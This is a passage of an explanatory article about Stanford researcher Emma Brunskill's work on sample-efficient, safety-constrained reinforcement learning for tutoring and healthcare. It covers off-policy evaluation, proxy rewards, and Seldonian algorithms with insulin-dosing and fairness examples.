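# Emma Brunskill's public case for reliable, human-centered AI in education and healthcare

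## What does Brunskill say changes when AI learns from people instead of games?

Emma Brunskill is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which decisions lead to the most reward. RL became famous through programs that play Go and video games. Brunskill wants to use it to teach students and help doctors treat patients, and since 2019 she has argued in talks and interviews that moving from games to people changes the technical problem. A system that practises on people must learn from few of them. Its designers also need to know how well it will do before they switch it on, and to have some assurance about the harm it could cause.

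Brunskill is an associate professor of computer science at Stanford and a faculty affiliate of HAI, its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, according to her official Stanford profile, *Emma Brunskill*. She received her doctorate from MIT in 2009 and taught at Carnegie Mellon University before joining Stanford. In a statement for a 2017 Stanford event, she linked healthcare and education, saying that chronic illness and the demand for educated workers are both rising, and that both call for help that can reach large numbers of people. In January 2020, Russ Altman, a Stanford colleague, interviewed her for his podcast, The Future of Everything. In the transcript, Stanford Engineering's *Emma Brunskill*, she calls education one of the biggest tools we have against poverty. She expects automation to send people back to learning throughout their lives, and she points out that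 anyone can copy good teaching software for places that lack good schools.

Most of Brunskill's detailed public statements date from 2019 and 2020. She gave *Better Reinforcement Learning for Human in the Loop Systems* (2019) at the Women in Data Science conference in March 2019, and *Reinforcement Learning to Improve People's Lives* (2019) at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that December. On 27 February 2020 she laid out the whole programme in a lecture on "Human-Focused Reinforcement Learning" for Georgia Tech's *GVU Center Brown Bag* (2020), a lunchtime series. She spoke at a NeurIPS workshop later that year. An undated research statement on her Stanford page seems to date from the same period. She also spoke in the first session of a Stanford summit in February 2025, listed in Stanford HAI's *AI Education Summit 2025 Agenda* (2025), and gave a keynote at AISTATS, a conference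 on AI and statistics, on 3 May 2026. AISTATS's *Keynote* (2026) includes her biography but no title or abstract for the talk.

### Reinforcement learning in a fractions lesson

Take a program that teaches fractions. At each point it has a *state*, a summary of where the student stands: which exercises she got right, say, and how long she took. It picks an *action*, such as the next exercise. The *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to every state. The *reward* is the number the system tries to maximise, and here it could be 1 if the student passes the quiz at the end of the unit and 0 if she fails. The *value* of a state is the total reward to expect from that point on under a given policy:

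V(s) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H], starting from state s,

where E stands for the average over everything that chance decides and H is the number of decisions still to come.

This invented example shows why value matters more than immediate reward. Suppose a "ready" student passes the quiz 90% of the time and a "shaky" one 40% of the time, and a review lesson makes a shaky student ready with probability 0.6. Sending a shaky student straight to the quiz is worth 0.40. Reviewing first is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, even though the review itself brings no immediate reward. When these probabilities are known, finding the best policy is a planning problem, which mathematicians have studied since the 1950s. In RL, the system starts without knowing the probabilities and has to discover them by acting.

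Theorists usually assume that the state contains everything from the past that matters for the future, and they call a problem with this property a Markov decision process (MDP). The assumption is harmless in most board games, but it is a strong one to make about a child.

### No simulator for students

Game-playing programs learn by failing. At Georgia Tech, Brunskill described systems that lose at Go millions of times before they reach human level, and she told Altman that programs for the old Atari games need orders of magnitude more practice than a person does. These failures are acceptable because a lost game uses only computing time. Robots can also do some of their learning in simulation, because physics simulators are fairly good, at least for tasks that don't involve delicate handling. Engineers can then transfer what the robot has learned to the real machine.

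Brunskill said we have no good simulator for human physiology, behaviour or learning. The trials therefore have to happen in the real world, where each bad decision affects someone. She gave Altman the example of a system that needs 100 million people to learn how best to teach fractions. That would be "a big deal", she said, and a system that learned from a few hundred students would be much better. The 100 million figure is illustrative, but her own classroom studies had involved only about 1,000 to 1,200 students, which took a lot of work and is very small compared with a Go experiment.

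Brunskill's group tried something close to building a simulator from the records of past students. They fitted models of student learning with between five and twenty states and used each one to plan a teaching policy. The ten-state model produced the best policy. Models with more states predicted held-out data better but led to worse teaching, so overfitting does not explain the result. Her explanation was that the planning step relied on the Markov assumption, which real students violated. A model can therefore forecast accurately what students do under the old lessons and still be a bad guide to which new lessons to give. This seems to me the most persuasive evidence in the talk that the lack of a simulator is more than a temporary problem.

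The reward changes as well. Pac-Man has a built-in score, but the outcomes people care about in a school, such as graduation or a job, are slow to arrive and hard to measure. Designers therefore use what she calls proxy rewards, such as test scores, and hope that these track the long-term outcome. As a result, a system could learn from very little data but optimize for the wrong thing.

Brunskill told the Georgia Tech audience that she had come to education rather naively, thinking one could more or less sprinkle RL over it. A decade later, she would not say the problem was solved.

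### What a slow learner costs

Brunskill uses two measures to define "learning from few people" precisely. One is *regret*, the total reward lost while learning, compared with making the best decisions from the first student onward. For example, if the best available lesson has an 80% pass rate and a weaker one has 60%, each student who gets the weaker lesson adds 0.2 expected passes to the regret. The total is 60 passes if 300 students get the weaker lesson and 200,000 if a million do.

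An experiment that splits 300 students evenly between the two lessons does much better. The 20-point difference will normally be nearly four times its standard error, and the regret is 30 passes. After that, everyone can have the better lesson. But a "few hundred students" are enough only because the gap is large. If the weaker lesson had a 78% pass rate, reaching the same confidence would take about 25,000 students. Tutoring is also a sequence of choices. With five possible activities at each of seven steps, there are 78,125 paths, far too many to try individually, so the system has to apply what it learns on one path to others.

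Brunskill admits that regret is a harsh standard. She compared it to asking how your life would have gone if you had attended a different kindergarten. The other measure, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, is gentler because it counts only mistakes that exceed a set tolerance. Under a PAC guarantee, the number of such mistakes will stay below a given limit with at least a chosen probability. In the example above, with a tolerance of five percentage points, every student who gets the 60% lesson counts as one mistake. With a tolerance of 25 points, none of them does, although each would still add to the regret.

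Brunskill says a system can keep these numbers low partly by exploring optimistically, which she explained to Altman with the example of a restaurant. Many people who try a bad dish would never order it again, but the chef may have had an off day. An optimist orders it a few more times and learns whether it is good, while a pessimist may never find out. In some settings, she said, one can prove that optimism is the fastest way to learn.

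An optimistic algorithm gives each action a bonus for uncertainty. A simplified version adds 1/√n to the action's average result after n trials. Suppose 200 students have taken lesson A and 60% passed, while four have taken lesson B and two passed. A scores 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.67 and B scores 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, so the next student gets B. If B's pass rate stays at 50%, its score drops below A's once about 35 students have taken it, and the algorithm goes back to A. By then, some thirty more students have taken a lesson that looked worse on the evidence so far. Trying restaurants this way risks only a few dull dinners, but experimenting in a classroom or a clinic needs a justification. Brunskill limits such live experimentation to cases where the stakes are low and nobody is sure what works.

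### Why some problems need more data

The Georgia Tech talk also included an example about driving. You want to leave the motorway, but another driver may not let you over in time. Missing the exit hardly matters if the next one is a quarter of a mile on, but if it is 50 miles on, you reach work in an hour instead of 17 minutes. How hard it is to learn depends on how much the value of the next state can vary.

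Ordinary statistics shows why. Suppose a drive is equally likely to take either of two times. If those times are 17 and 18 minutes, a single drive gives the average to within about half a minute. If they are 17 and 60 minutes, it takes about 460 drives to estimate the average to within a minute. (The odds and the 18 minutes are my additions.) In the fractions lesson, the corresponding spread is the gap between the value of 0.9 for a ready student and 0.4 for a shaky one.

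*Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) gives the formal result. Its proof uses terms in which a measure of that spread is divided by √n, where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried an action in a state. Two kinds of problem turn out to be easy. In one, nothing is random, so there is no spread. In the other, called a bandit, an action has no effect on the next state, so there is no need to plan ahead. Researchers already knew that both were easy, but earlier methods had to be given the kind of problem in advance. Brunskill describes her group's algorithm as the first general one to benefit from an easy problem without that information.

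According to Brunskill's statement, for about twenty years nobody knew how fast any learner could be, even in the simplest RL settings. Her group also settled this worst-case question for *tabular* problems that run in episodes, where every state can be listed in a table. They proved upper and lower bounds that match in the dominant term, for both regret and PAC.

Real tutoring rarely fits in a table. Thirty skills, each of which a student has either mastered or not, make more than a billion states. A practical system has to estimate values with a formula that covers many states at once, and Brunskill reported in a statement from about 2020 that strong worst-case results were unknown even when that formula was linear. Theorists, including her own group, were working on the problem. Her Stanford University profile lists a 2020 paper with regret bounds for a randomised algorithm that uses a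 linear formula. I think the tabular theorems help explain what makes learning hard, but they don't guarantee how well a tutor will work in a school.

A system can also learn from fewer people by applying what it learns from one person to others. Treating everyone alike ignores real differences, but if the system starts afresh with each student, the course ends before it has learned much. Brunskill's group studied a middle ground in which each learner belongs to one of a few unknown types, so the system later mainly has to work out each new learner's type. They proved that this speeds up learning across related tasks. On a Yahoo dataset of 500,000 users, the same idea produced clearly better news recommendations than either extreme.

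### Why she wants proofs, and what for

Many RL researchers rely on experiments. At Georgia Tech, Brunskill objected that a successful method has usually passed between one and fifty benchmarks (the standard Atari set has about fifty games). That doesn't guarantee it will work in the next domain, whereas a theorem covers every problem that meets its assumptions, even before deployment. She is also thinking of users without a doctorate in computer science, who cannot tell when an algorithm is about to go wrong. With Altman, she compared RL to aircraft autopilots. Engineers verify autopilot software before it flies, and she said RL would need similar guarantees to be robust enough for the real world.

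A guarantee that holds for every Markov decision process (MDP) applies to students only if they behave like an MDP with the states the designer chose, and Brunskill's own ten-state result shows how that assumption can fail. In her abstract for MIT CSAIL's *Towards Better Reinforcement Learning for High Stakes Domains*, she names the gap between theory and practice as one of the key problems to work on.

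Brunskill hopes for human-AI systems that do better than either humans or AI alone, not for AI that replaces teachers. She told the Georgia Tech audience that some people expect AI to take over entirely, while others think humans already do about as well as possible, so a machine should simply imitate them. She rejects both views because teaching and medicine can still improve. In one small example from the Q&A, her systems sometimes learn to stop using certain activities because the data show that they don't help, and a teacher who sees which ones were dropped can design better ones. Her group has also built algorithms that decide when to ask a person to add new options. However, the main experiments in the talk compare a learned policy with an existing one, so they don't test whether a human-machine team does better than each partner alone.

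### The contrast in 2026

Six years later, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the statistical side of the field in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* and made much the same distinction. They argue that deep RL has succeeded where the system can practise extensively on the real environment or a faithful simulator, and where the environment stays much the same afterwards. Their main example is a program that trained entirely in simulation, then beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo using a fixed policy. Systems that interact with people often lack both advantages, because exploration can harm users, burden them or drive them away.

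Brunskill says less about the second condition. People, curricula and technology change within a few years, so even a system that learned from a few hundred students may have to learn again for the next few hundred. She touched on this at Georgia Tech, where she said that designers keep adding features and sensors and that researchers should stop treating the sets of states and actions as fixed. But a regret bound for an unchanging MDP does not cover such changes.

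Gazi and colleagues are also less enthusiastic about regret. Nobody can observe it outside an invented example, because computing it requires the value of the best policy, which nobody knows. (I could put the loss at 60 passes only because I made up the 80%.) They find worst-case bounds too conservative for many real applications. They add that an algorithm with a good guarantee on its total regret can still do very badly with its first users, and in healthcare the first users matter as much as the rest. Brunskill would probably accept much of this. In her own statement, she observes that RL works far better in practice than the worst case suggests, and her motorway result was an attempt to explain why.

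The survey qualifies her contrast mainly on simulators. Researchers now build rough ones from earlier data and use them to choose between algorithms before a trial. Most of these assume that the environment is stable and Markovian, so they have the same weakness as her student models. They can still be useful, as in HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that prompts people to walk more. Its first trial used no learning algorithm. The designers randomised whether each participant got a suggestion, with 60-40 odds, and recorded the steps that followed. The second trial was for a different population, people with mildly raised blood pressure, and used an algorithm that learned separately for each person. The designers kept it simple. It looked only one step ahead, and its reward combined the next half hour's step count with an estimate of longer-term benefit from the first trial. They also used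 the first trial's data to set the algorithm's starting assumptions and to build simulations for comparing candidate designs. They kept the probability of every action away from 0 and 1, which probably reduced the benefit to participants in the short term but left a record of varied decisions from which the team could estimate how other policies would have done.

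## How can a system be judged before it is used on people?

Brunskill starts with the large amount of data that schools, hospitals and websites already hold about past decisions and what followed them. The difficulty is that judging a new system from this data requires what she calls "what if" reasoning. In the Stanford Engineering interview, she asked how much better a listener's life would have been if he had gone for coffee instead of listening to the podcast, which nobody can observe. Similarly, a student's record shows how she did after the lessons she got, but not how she would have done after different ones. Researchers use the term *off-policy evaluation* for estimating how well a new policy would do from data collected under a different one.

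At Georgia Tech, Brunskill showed how quickly the number of useful patient records shrinks. In her example, a new policy would put certain patients on a ventilator, sedate those who are uncomfortable, and then give some of them drugs to raise their blood pressure. Judging the policy requires records of past patients whose doctors happened to do all of these things. Each step leaves fewer such patients, and only five or six remained.

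### Building a model

One way around this is to fit a model of how students or patients respond, then run the new policy in the model. Because the model uses every record, its estimates vary little from one dataset to the next. But if the model has the wrong form, its estimates will be wrong, and more data won't correct them.

Brunskill's ten-state result, in which models that predicted students better produced worse teaching policies, comes from work on an educational game. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, including Brunskill, 2014) explains why this can happen. A model gets a good prediction score by matching everything in the data, including things that don't matter for the decision. A tea-making robot could score well by predicting the exact temperature of lukewarm water, when its decision depends only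 on whether the kettle has boiled. The team never taught anyone with the larger models' policies. They estimated how well those policies would perform off-policy, using the next method, though Brunskill presented the result in her lecture as how good each policy is once deployed.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* needs no model of the student. It gives more weight to past students whose lessons resemble those the new policy would have chosen. Brunskill uses painkillers as an example. If doctors gave aspirin half the time and the new policy would give it three-quarters of the time (the second figure is invented), each aspirin patient counts 1.5 times and every other patient counts 0.5 times.

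With a sequence of T decisions, the weights multiply:

w = [p_new(a₁) / p_old(a₁)] × [p_new(a₂) / p_old(a₂)] × … × [p_new(a_T) / p_old(a_T)]

Here p_new(a₁) is the probability that the new policy would pick the action the student actually got at the first step, and p_old(a₁) is the probability that the old policy would. At later steps, both probabilities take her history into account. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of weight times total reward over all n students:

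V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_nG_n) / n

This estimate is *unbiased*, which means that its errors would average out to zero over many datasets. Any single dataset can still mislead badly.

Suppose the old policy chose between two activities by tossing a fair coin, ten times per student, and the new policy is one fixed sequence of ten. A student's record matches that sequence with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 11 of 11,000 students will match. Each of them gets a weight of 1,024, and everyone else gets zero. If the true pass rate under the new sequence is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of about 24 percentage points and can exceed 100% by chance. Cutting the error to two points would take about 1.5 million records. A live trial would need only 600 students for the same precision, but it would mean trying the new policy on students, which the evaluation was meant to avoid.

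With twenty choices, the chance of a match falls to about one in a million, so there is a 99% chance that none of the 11,000 students matches and the estimate is zero. If one student does match and passes, the estimated pass rate is about 9,500%. The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare, impossibly high values balance the zeros, but it is useless. Anyone comparing policies this way would nearly always reject the twenty-step sequence, however good it was. Brunskill writes that her group showed more generally that choosing policies by unbiased estimates can be systematically wrong.

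### Doubly robust estimates and MAGIC

The two methods fail in different ways, so statisticians combine them. A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct the model's mistakes. For a single decision it averages this quantity over students:

v(s) + w × [r − q(s, a)]

The first term, v(s), is the model's prediction for a student in state s under the new policy. The reward she got is r, and q(s, a) is the model's prediction for the activity she had. The estimate tends to be good if the model is accurate, and it stays unbiased even with a bad model if the old policy's probabilities are known. Jiang and Li extended the idea to sequences of decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015). In the ten-choice example, a crude model that predicts a 55% pass rate for everyone under the new sequence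 would cut the standard error from 24 points to 15, because the weight of 1,024 would multiply only the gap between the outcome and 0.55.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, took this further by no longer requiring zero bias. They argued that users want a small mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the truth and equals variance plus the square of the bias. A little bias is therefore worth accepting if it removes a lot of variance. This was a change of position for Brunskill, who two years earlier, with Mandel and other colleagues, had rejected a lower-variance form of importance sampling for high-stakes uses because it was biased.

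Their first new estimator, *weighted doubly robust*, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of students. Making the same change to plain importance sampling in the ten-choice example turns the estimate into the pass rate among the eleven or so students who match. This estimate can't exceed 100%, and its standard error is also about 15 points.

The second estimator, MAGIC, blends importance sampling with the model. It computes a range of estimates. The first uses only the model, the next uses importance weights for the first decision and the model for the rest, and so on until the weights cover the whole sequence. MAGIC then takes the weighted average of these estimates that should have the smallest mean squared error. Their variances can be estimated from the data, but their biases are harder to estimate because they depend on the unknown true value. Thomas and Brunskill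 estimated each bias by measuring how far the estimate falls outside a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate.

An invented example that blends only the two extremes shows the effect. The model predicts a pass rate of 50%, with a standard error of two points, while the weighted estimate is 62%, with a standard error of 15 points and an interval from 52% to 72%. The model's prediction is only two points below the interval, so its bias looks small, and the best blend gives the model about 97% of the weight. With about 600,000 records instead of 11,000, the interval might narrow to 61–63%. The model's prediction would then be 11 points below the interval, and its weight would drop to about 3%.

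Thomas and Brunskill tested MAGIC only in small simulations, where they could compute the right answer. In most of them it matched or beat the better of the two methods it combines, though the model alone was slightly better where it was accurate. MAGIC did best when the early steps involved uncertainty that later cleared up, as when a tutor does not yet know what a new student understands. Brunskill told the Georgia Tech audience that MAGIC needed roughly a tenth of the data for the same accuracy. She also described colleagues' work on sepsis, with about 20,000 intensive-care patients, in which weighted doubly robust was the only method precise enough to show that a new policy looked reliably better.

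Brunskill says MAGIC was still the best method in some settings in a 2020 comparison. In 2024, her group published OPERA, which re-weights and combines several estimators. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites OPERA.

### The Refraction test

The best evidence that this works on real students comes from Refraction, the game in Mandel and colleagues' paper. Players split laser beams to send the right fraction of power to each spaceship. More than 500,000 people had played it, but many online players soon quit. The team wanted to find an order of lessons that would keep them playing.

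The game's early part had seven concepts, each with two to four levels, and a policy had to choose six of them, one at a time. Some concepts had to come before others, which left 560 possible fixed orders and many adaptive ones. For about six weeks the game chose at random among the permitted concepts, and 11,300 players reached the first choice. The reward was the number of concepts a player completed after the first, and the last counted only if the player also passed a final test level.

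Even with 11,300 players, the data were thin, because an even split would give each fixed order only about 20 players, and many players quit early. The team reduced the problem by weighting each reward only by the choices that came before it, so a player who left the recommended path at the fourth concept still helped to evaluate the first three. They also trained on data from some periods and tested on data from others, because the mix of players changed during school holidays.

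The researchers then tested four policies on 2,000 new players, 500 for each. The adaptive policy beat both random ordering and the designers' own order by 32%, or 0.38 of a concept, which is roughly one level of the game. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 against random). The designers' order, which they had playtested extensively, did slightly worse than random, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The best fixed order showed no significant gain over random either. In practice, the adaptive policy simply sent players down one of two fixed paths, depending on how they did in the introduction.

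Brunskill says her group used old data to predict a 30% improvement in persistence, and then found a 30% improvement with new players. The original paper supports a weaker claim. Mandel and colleagues gave no single predicted percentage. They reported that all four live results fell inside the 95% intervals they had calculated beforehand, and described the spread in most of their estimates as fairly high. The estimates still succeeded in picking out a good policy from a long list before any student tried it.

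Refraction was also close to ideal for importance sampling because the sequences were short, a computer had made the choices in the old data, and the team knew the exact probability of each choice.

### What the reward stands for

Players can keep playing without learning any fractions. Mandel and colleagues did not measure learning, because players could leave at any moment and an exit test would have missed most of them. They argued that players can't learn from a game after they quit, and that finishing a set of levels takes some mastery, but they admitted that players could eventually get through most levels by trial and error.

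Brunskill counts test scores as a proxy reward, a stand-in for outcomes such as graduation and jobs. Persistence in Refraction is a less direct measure of those outcomes, since it is at best a proxy for what a test would measure. No off-policy method can fix this, because even a perfect estimator would only predict how many levels students will finish.

One response is to look for early signs that track a later outcome. *Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data* (Gao, Leon and colleagues, 2024), with Brunskill as senior author, tried to predict results on tests taken months later from the first two to five hours of a student's software logs. It used data from 739 children in Uganda using a reading game from the charity War Child, 2,644 American students using the maths tutor MATHia, and 428 seventh-graders using the maths tutor iReady. The most useful signs were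 ordinary ones, such as the share of problems a student got right and the number of attempts each took. A few hours of logs predicted the results about as well as the full record did.

The predictions were most accurate for students at the top and bottom. When a model put a student in the bottom fifth, it was right 77% of the time in Uganda, 70% for MATHia and 57% for iReady. For the top fifth, the figures were 72%, 61% and 88%. The models did poorly for students in the middle and could not reliably predict individual scores. They also missed most of the students who needed help. In MATHia, the model identified only 44% of those who went on to miss the passing level. It classified 74% of all students correctly, compared with 64% if it had called everyone "on track".

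In Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Role of Intelligent Tutors in K-12 Education* (2025), Brunskill says that predicting students' final scores from short logs of their software use could help teachers or the software support struggling students and challenge those who are thriving. The article adds that these logs predict scores about as well as a separate pre-test. That held in Uganda, where each explained about 40% of the variation in final scores, but in iReady the pre-test explained up to 66% and the logs 41%. The researchers want more validation before anyone uses the predictions, partly because a teacher might give up on a child who is predicted to fail.

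Using such a prediction as a reward would be even riskier. Students with high success rates in today's software tend to do well on exams, but a system designed to maximise the success rate could set easier problems. Trusting the proxy would require evidence that policies that raise success rates also raise exam results, and this study did not compare policies.

### A larger test with shorter decisions

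*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a much bigger test of offline evaluation in tutoring. The team worked at Carnegie Mellon and CK-12, a non-profit with free online courses. Brunskill was not an author. When a student gets a question wrong, CK-12's software can show a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, some definitions or nothing extra. For several months, the software chose among these at random. The team used the logs of about a million students in six science courses to estimate the effect of 43,355 of these options, then picked one for each question.

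They then compared the chosen options with random ones in 166,000 live practice sessions. In biology, they had estimated offline that success on the second attempt would rise from 55.1% to 66.4%. In live use it rose from 58.5% to 68.3%, a gain of 9.8 points instead of the expected 11.3. In the other five courses, it rose by 4.0 to 8.3 points. The share of sessions in which students reached their practice target also rose in every course, by one to four points.

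Off-policy evaluation is much easier here than in the ten-choice example because there is only one decision to match. A biology question had about six options, so roughly one student in six had seen any given option. The study is good evidence that offline estimates are accurate for single decisions with plenty of randomised data, but it provides little evidence about long courses of teaching.

The proxy problem also recurred. Session-wide measures were so noisy that, for most questions, the team chose options by second-attempt success instead. Yet across the options for a given biology question, that measure had almost no correlation (0.04) with success on the next question.

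Personalisation added almost nothing. Among roughly 7,500 options, the team found only four cases where tailoring the choice of help to the student significantly beat giving everyone the same help. Most questions tested recall, and the results might differ for deeper material. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with Refraction, where adapting to the player seemed to matter. Schmucker and colleagues also cite a 2023 offline analysis, co-written by Brunskill, that used data from 270 people and found little difference between a personalised tutoring policy and one that ignored student features.

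### What the records leave out

Brunskill concedes two limits that better estimators can't remove. One is *coverage*. She said at Georgia Tech that if no doctor ever prescribed Tylenol, the records can't show what it would have done. Formally, the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Thin coverage is also dangerous, because a learning system tends to overestimate how well an action works and can base its choice on the one person who happened to do well.

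The other is *confounding*, which arises when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. Altman, a physician, told Brunskill that he may choose a once-a-day drug for a patient with two jobs and children because that patient won't manage four doses, and that he rarely writes the reason down. Brunskill replied that an algorithm needs such information to predict reliably how well a new policy will work. Teachers also base decisions on information that isn't recorded in any database.

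Suppose two drugs work equally well, and that with either one, 80% of patients with time to spare recover but only 50% of overstretched patients do. Doctors give the once-a-day drug to 80% of the overstretched patients and 20% of the others. If the two groups are the same size, the recovery rate in the records would be 56% for the once-a-day drug and 74% for its rival. This 18-point gap comes entirely from which patients got which drug, and adding a million more records would make it look more certain without correcting it.

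Brunskill calls the usual assumption that the data contain everything the doctors used to make their decisions "almost definitely wrong". Her group has worked on *sensitivity analysis*, which estimates how far the conclusion could shift if a hidden factor of a given strength had influenced those decisions. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) cites one of the resulting papers, which Brunskill wrote with Namkoong, Keramati and Yadlowsky. The analysis gives a range instead of a single number, and someone still has to judge how strong the hidden factor might be.

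This limits how far the classroom successes carry over to medicine. In both Refraction and the CK-12 study, software made the original choices at random, whereas doctors choose treatments for reasons that hospital records may not include. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of RL in healthcare, finds that live testing is rarely feasible because it puts patients at risk, and that studies evaluate their policies offline in inconsistent ways. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) still uses Thomas and Brunskill's weighted doubly robust estimator, alongside three others, and has to estimate from the data how likely the old policy was to choose each action. Agreement among the four estimators gives some protection against a flaw in any one of them, but not against a missing fact, because all four use the same records.

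## What guarantees does she ask for, and do they reach wider AI safety concerns?

A new policy can improve the average result and still hurt some of the people it serves. Brunskill calls for some assurance against that when she compares RL with aircraft autopilots. At Georgia Tech, she showed a list of her own school district's goals: every student performing at or above grade level and discovering their passions, equity, and support for teachers, all on a finite budget. Standard RL, as she teaches it, instead maximises one expected reward.

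Designers can combine several goals into one number by subtracting a penalty for each harm, but someone has to choose the size of each penalty. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, uses a simulated hiring program to show why that choice is hard. To keep the gap in average prediction error between two groups of applicants below 0.1, the penalty needed a weight of about 4.9. Finding that weight required far more data than an employer would have, but an employer can say how large a gap is acceptable.

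Their method, published in Science with Brunskill as senior author, therefore lets users state the limit directly. Philip Thomas, the first author, is a former postdoc of hers who now works at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The team calls such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's Foundation novels.

### From a stated limit to a tested policy

The user supplies one or more behavioural constraints and the largest chance of failure they will accept, written δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

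Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns for that data, and g measures how far the policy's harm exceeds the user's limit. With δ = 0.05, if someone repeated the whole process on many fresh datasets, at most 5% of the runs would return a policy that breaks the limit. This doesn't mean that each patient has a 95% chance of staying safe. The constraint usually concerns an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still harm some people.

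The paper's algorithm for predicting grades splits the data in two. It uses the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass a test on the second part. In that test, it calculates a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's harm. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the candidate, and otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The test uses separate data because a candidate chosen for looking safe on certain records will usually look safer on those records than it really is.

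At Georgia Tech, Brunskill described a simpler version for cases where the designer has a short list of policies. The algorithm tests every policy on the same data and returns the one with the highest estimated reward among those that pass. She thinks it is important that the algorithm can return no policy. It probably couldn't meet every goal on her school district's list, and reporting this would at least start a conversation with the people who wrote the list. So far, though, the algorithm can't distinguish between conflicting goals and too little data.

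### What 1,000 cases can establish

Suppose a user wants a policy to harm fewer than 5% of people and sets δ at 0.05. The algorithm has 1,000 independent test cases, each showing whether the policy caused harm. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the margin to add to the observed rate:

margin = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of cases, and the margin is about 3.9 percentage points. A policy that harmed 1% of the test cases passes with a ceiling of 4.9%, while one that harmed 2% fails with a ceiling of 5.9%, even though its true harm rate may well be below 5%.

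Testing ten policies makes this harder, because ten 5% risks of error could add up to 50%. The algorithm therefore limits each test to a 0.5% risk of error, which raises the margin to about 5.1 points. With 1,000 cases, no policy can pass, even one that harmed nobody. With about 1,700 cases, a policy with an observed rate of 1% could pass.

Hoeffding's inequality is this cautious because it assumes nothing about the outcomes except their range. When harm is recorded as yes or no, an exact calculation for a single policy gives an upper bound of 2.9% for an observed rate of 2%, so the policy passes easily. Evaluating a policy from old records is harder, because Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of the values. In the earlier example with ten choices per student, importance weights reach 1,024, which would make the margin 1,024 times as wide.

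For this reason, Thomas and colleagues often use Student's t-test instead, which needs much less data but assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve. They call algorithms that rely on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*. The approximation can fail when harm is rare and the sample is small. If a policy harms 8% of people, there is an 8% chance that 30 test cases include no harm, and the t-test would then put its ceiling on the harm rate at zero. This unsafe policy would pass 8% of the time, when the user had asked for at most 5%.

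The team also tried the method on exam scores and university grades from 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard prediction methods overestimated men's grades relative to women's by about 0.27 points on a four-point scale. Versions constrained to keep this gap within 0.05 points, with 95% confidence, kept it to 0.03 or less but made slightly larger errors overall. A simple penalty reduced the gap to 0.04 with a weight of 1 but left it at 0.26 with a weight of 0.1, and a user couldn't easily have known which weight to pick.

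### The insulin experiment

People with type 1 diabetes often use a calculator to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal. The version in the Science paper uses this formula:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

CF and CR are settings that a doctor tunes for each patient. For the main simulated patient, CR = 10 and CF = 12.5 work well, while CR = 8.5 and CF = 10 often cause dangerously low blood sugar. If this patient has a blood sugar of 158 against a target of 108 and is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, the good settings give 10 units and the bad ones about 12. (The meal is invented.)

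The researchers used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Each simulated day, the calculator drew its settings at random from a range that a doctor might propose. The algorithm then considered 27 narrower ranges. Its reward penalised any departure from the target blood sugar level, with low readings counting twice as much as high ones. Its constraint required 95% confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common or more severe for this patient.

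In 200 trials, the constrained algorithm never returned settings that made low blood sugar worse. The same algorithm without the constraint often did when it had little data, even though its reward also penalised low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm sometimes found an improvement after one month and always did after about five. In her research statement, Brunskill gives the figure as three to five months. The delay was a minor drawback, because the unconstrained algorithm took about 75 days to become safe 95% of the time, and by then the constrained one was frequently returning solutions.

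This is good evidence that the test can work with a realistic amount of data, but the setting was easy. It had only two parameters to tune, the daily choices were random, and the simulated patient's metabolism stayed the same. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to try the algorithm on real people, and at Georgia Tech Brunskill called it "only a tiny step" towards clinical use.

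In the same experiment, the new settings increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar, a harm that the constraint did not rule out. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. They checked all 27 options and confirmed that each one either broke this constraint or lowered the reward.

### A tutor that was worse for women

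Averages can also hide unfairness between groups. If a new tutor raises scores by 10 points for the 80% of its students who are men and lowers them by 20 for the women, the average still goes up by 4 points.

Brunskill, Thomas and their collaborators presented *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* at NeurIPS in December 2019. For the paper, they deliberately built a tutor that made worse tutoring decisions for women than for men, and collected data from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. An algorithm that optimized only average results would have chosen the tutor that did much better for men. Their new algorithm, RobinHood, had to find a policy that was not much worse than the existing one for either group.

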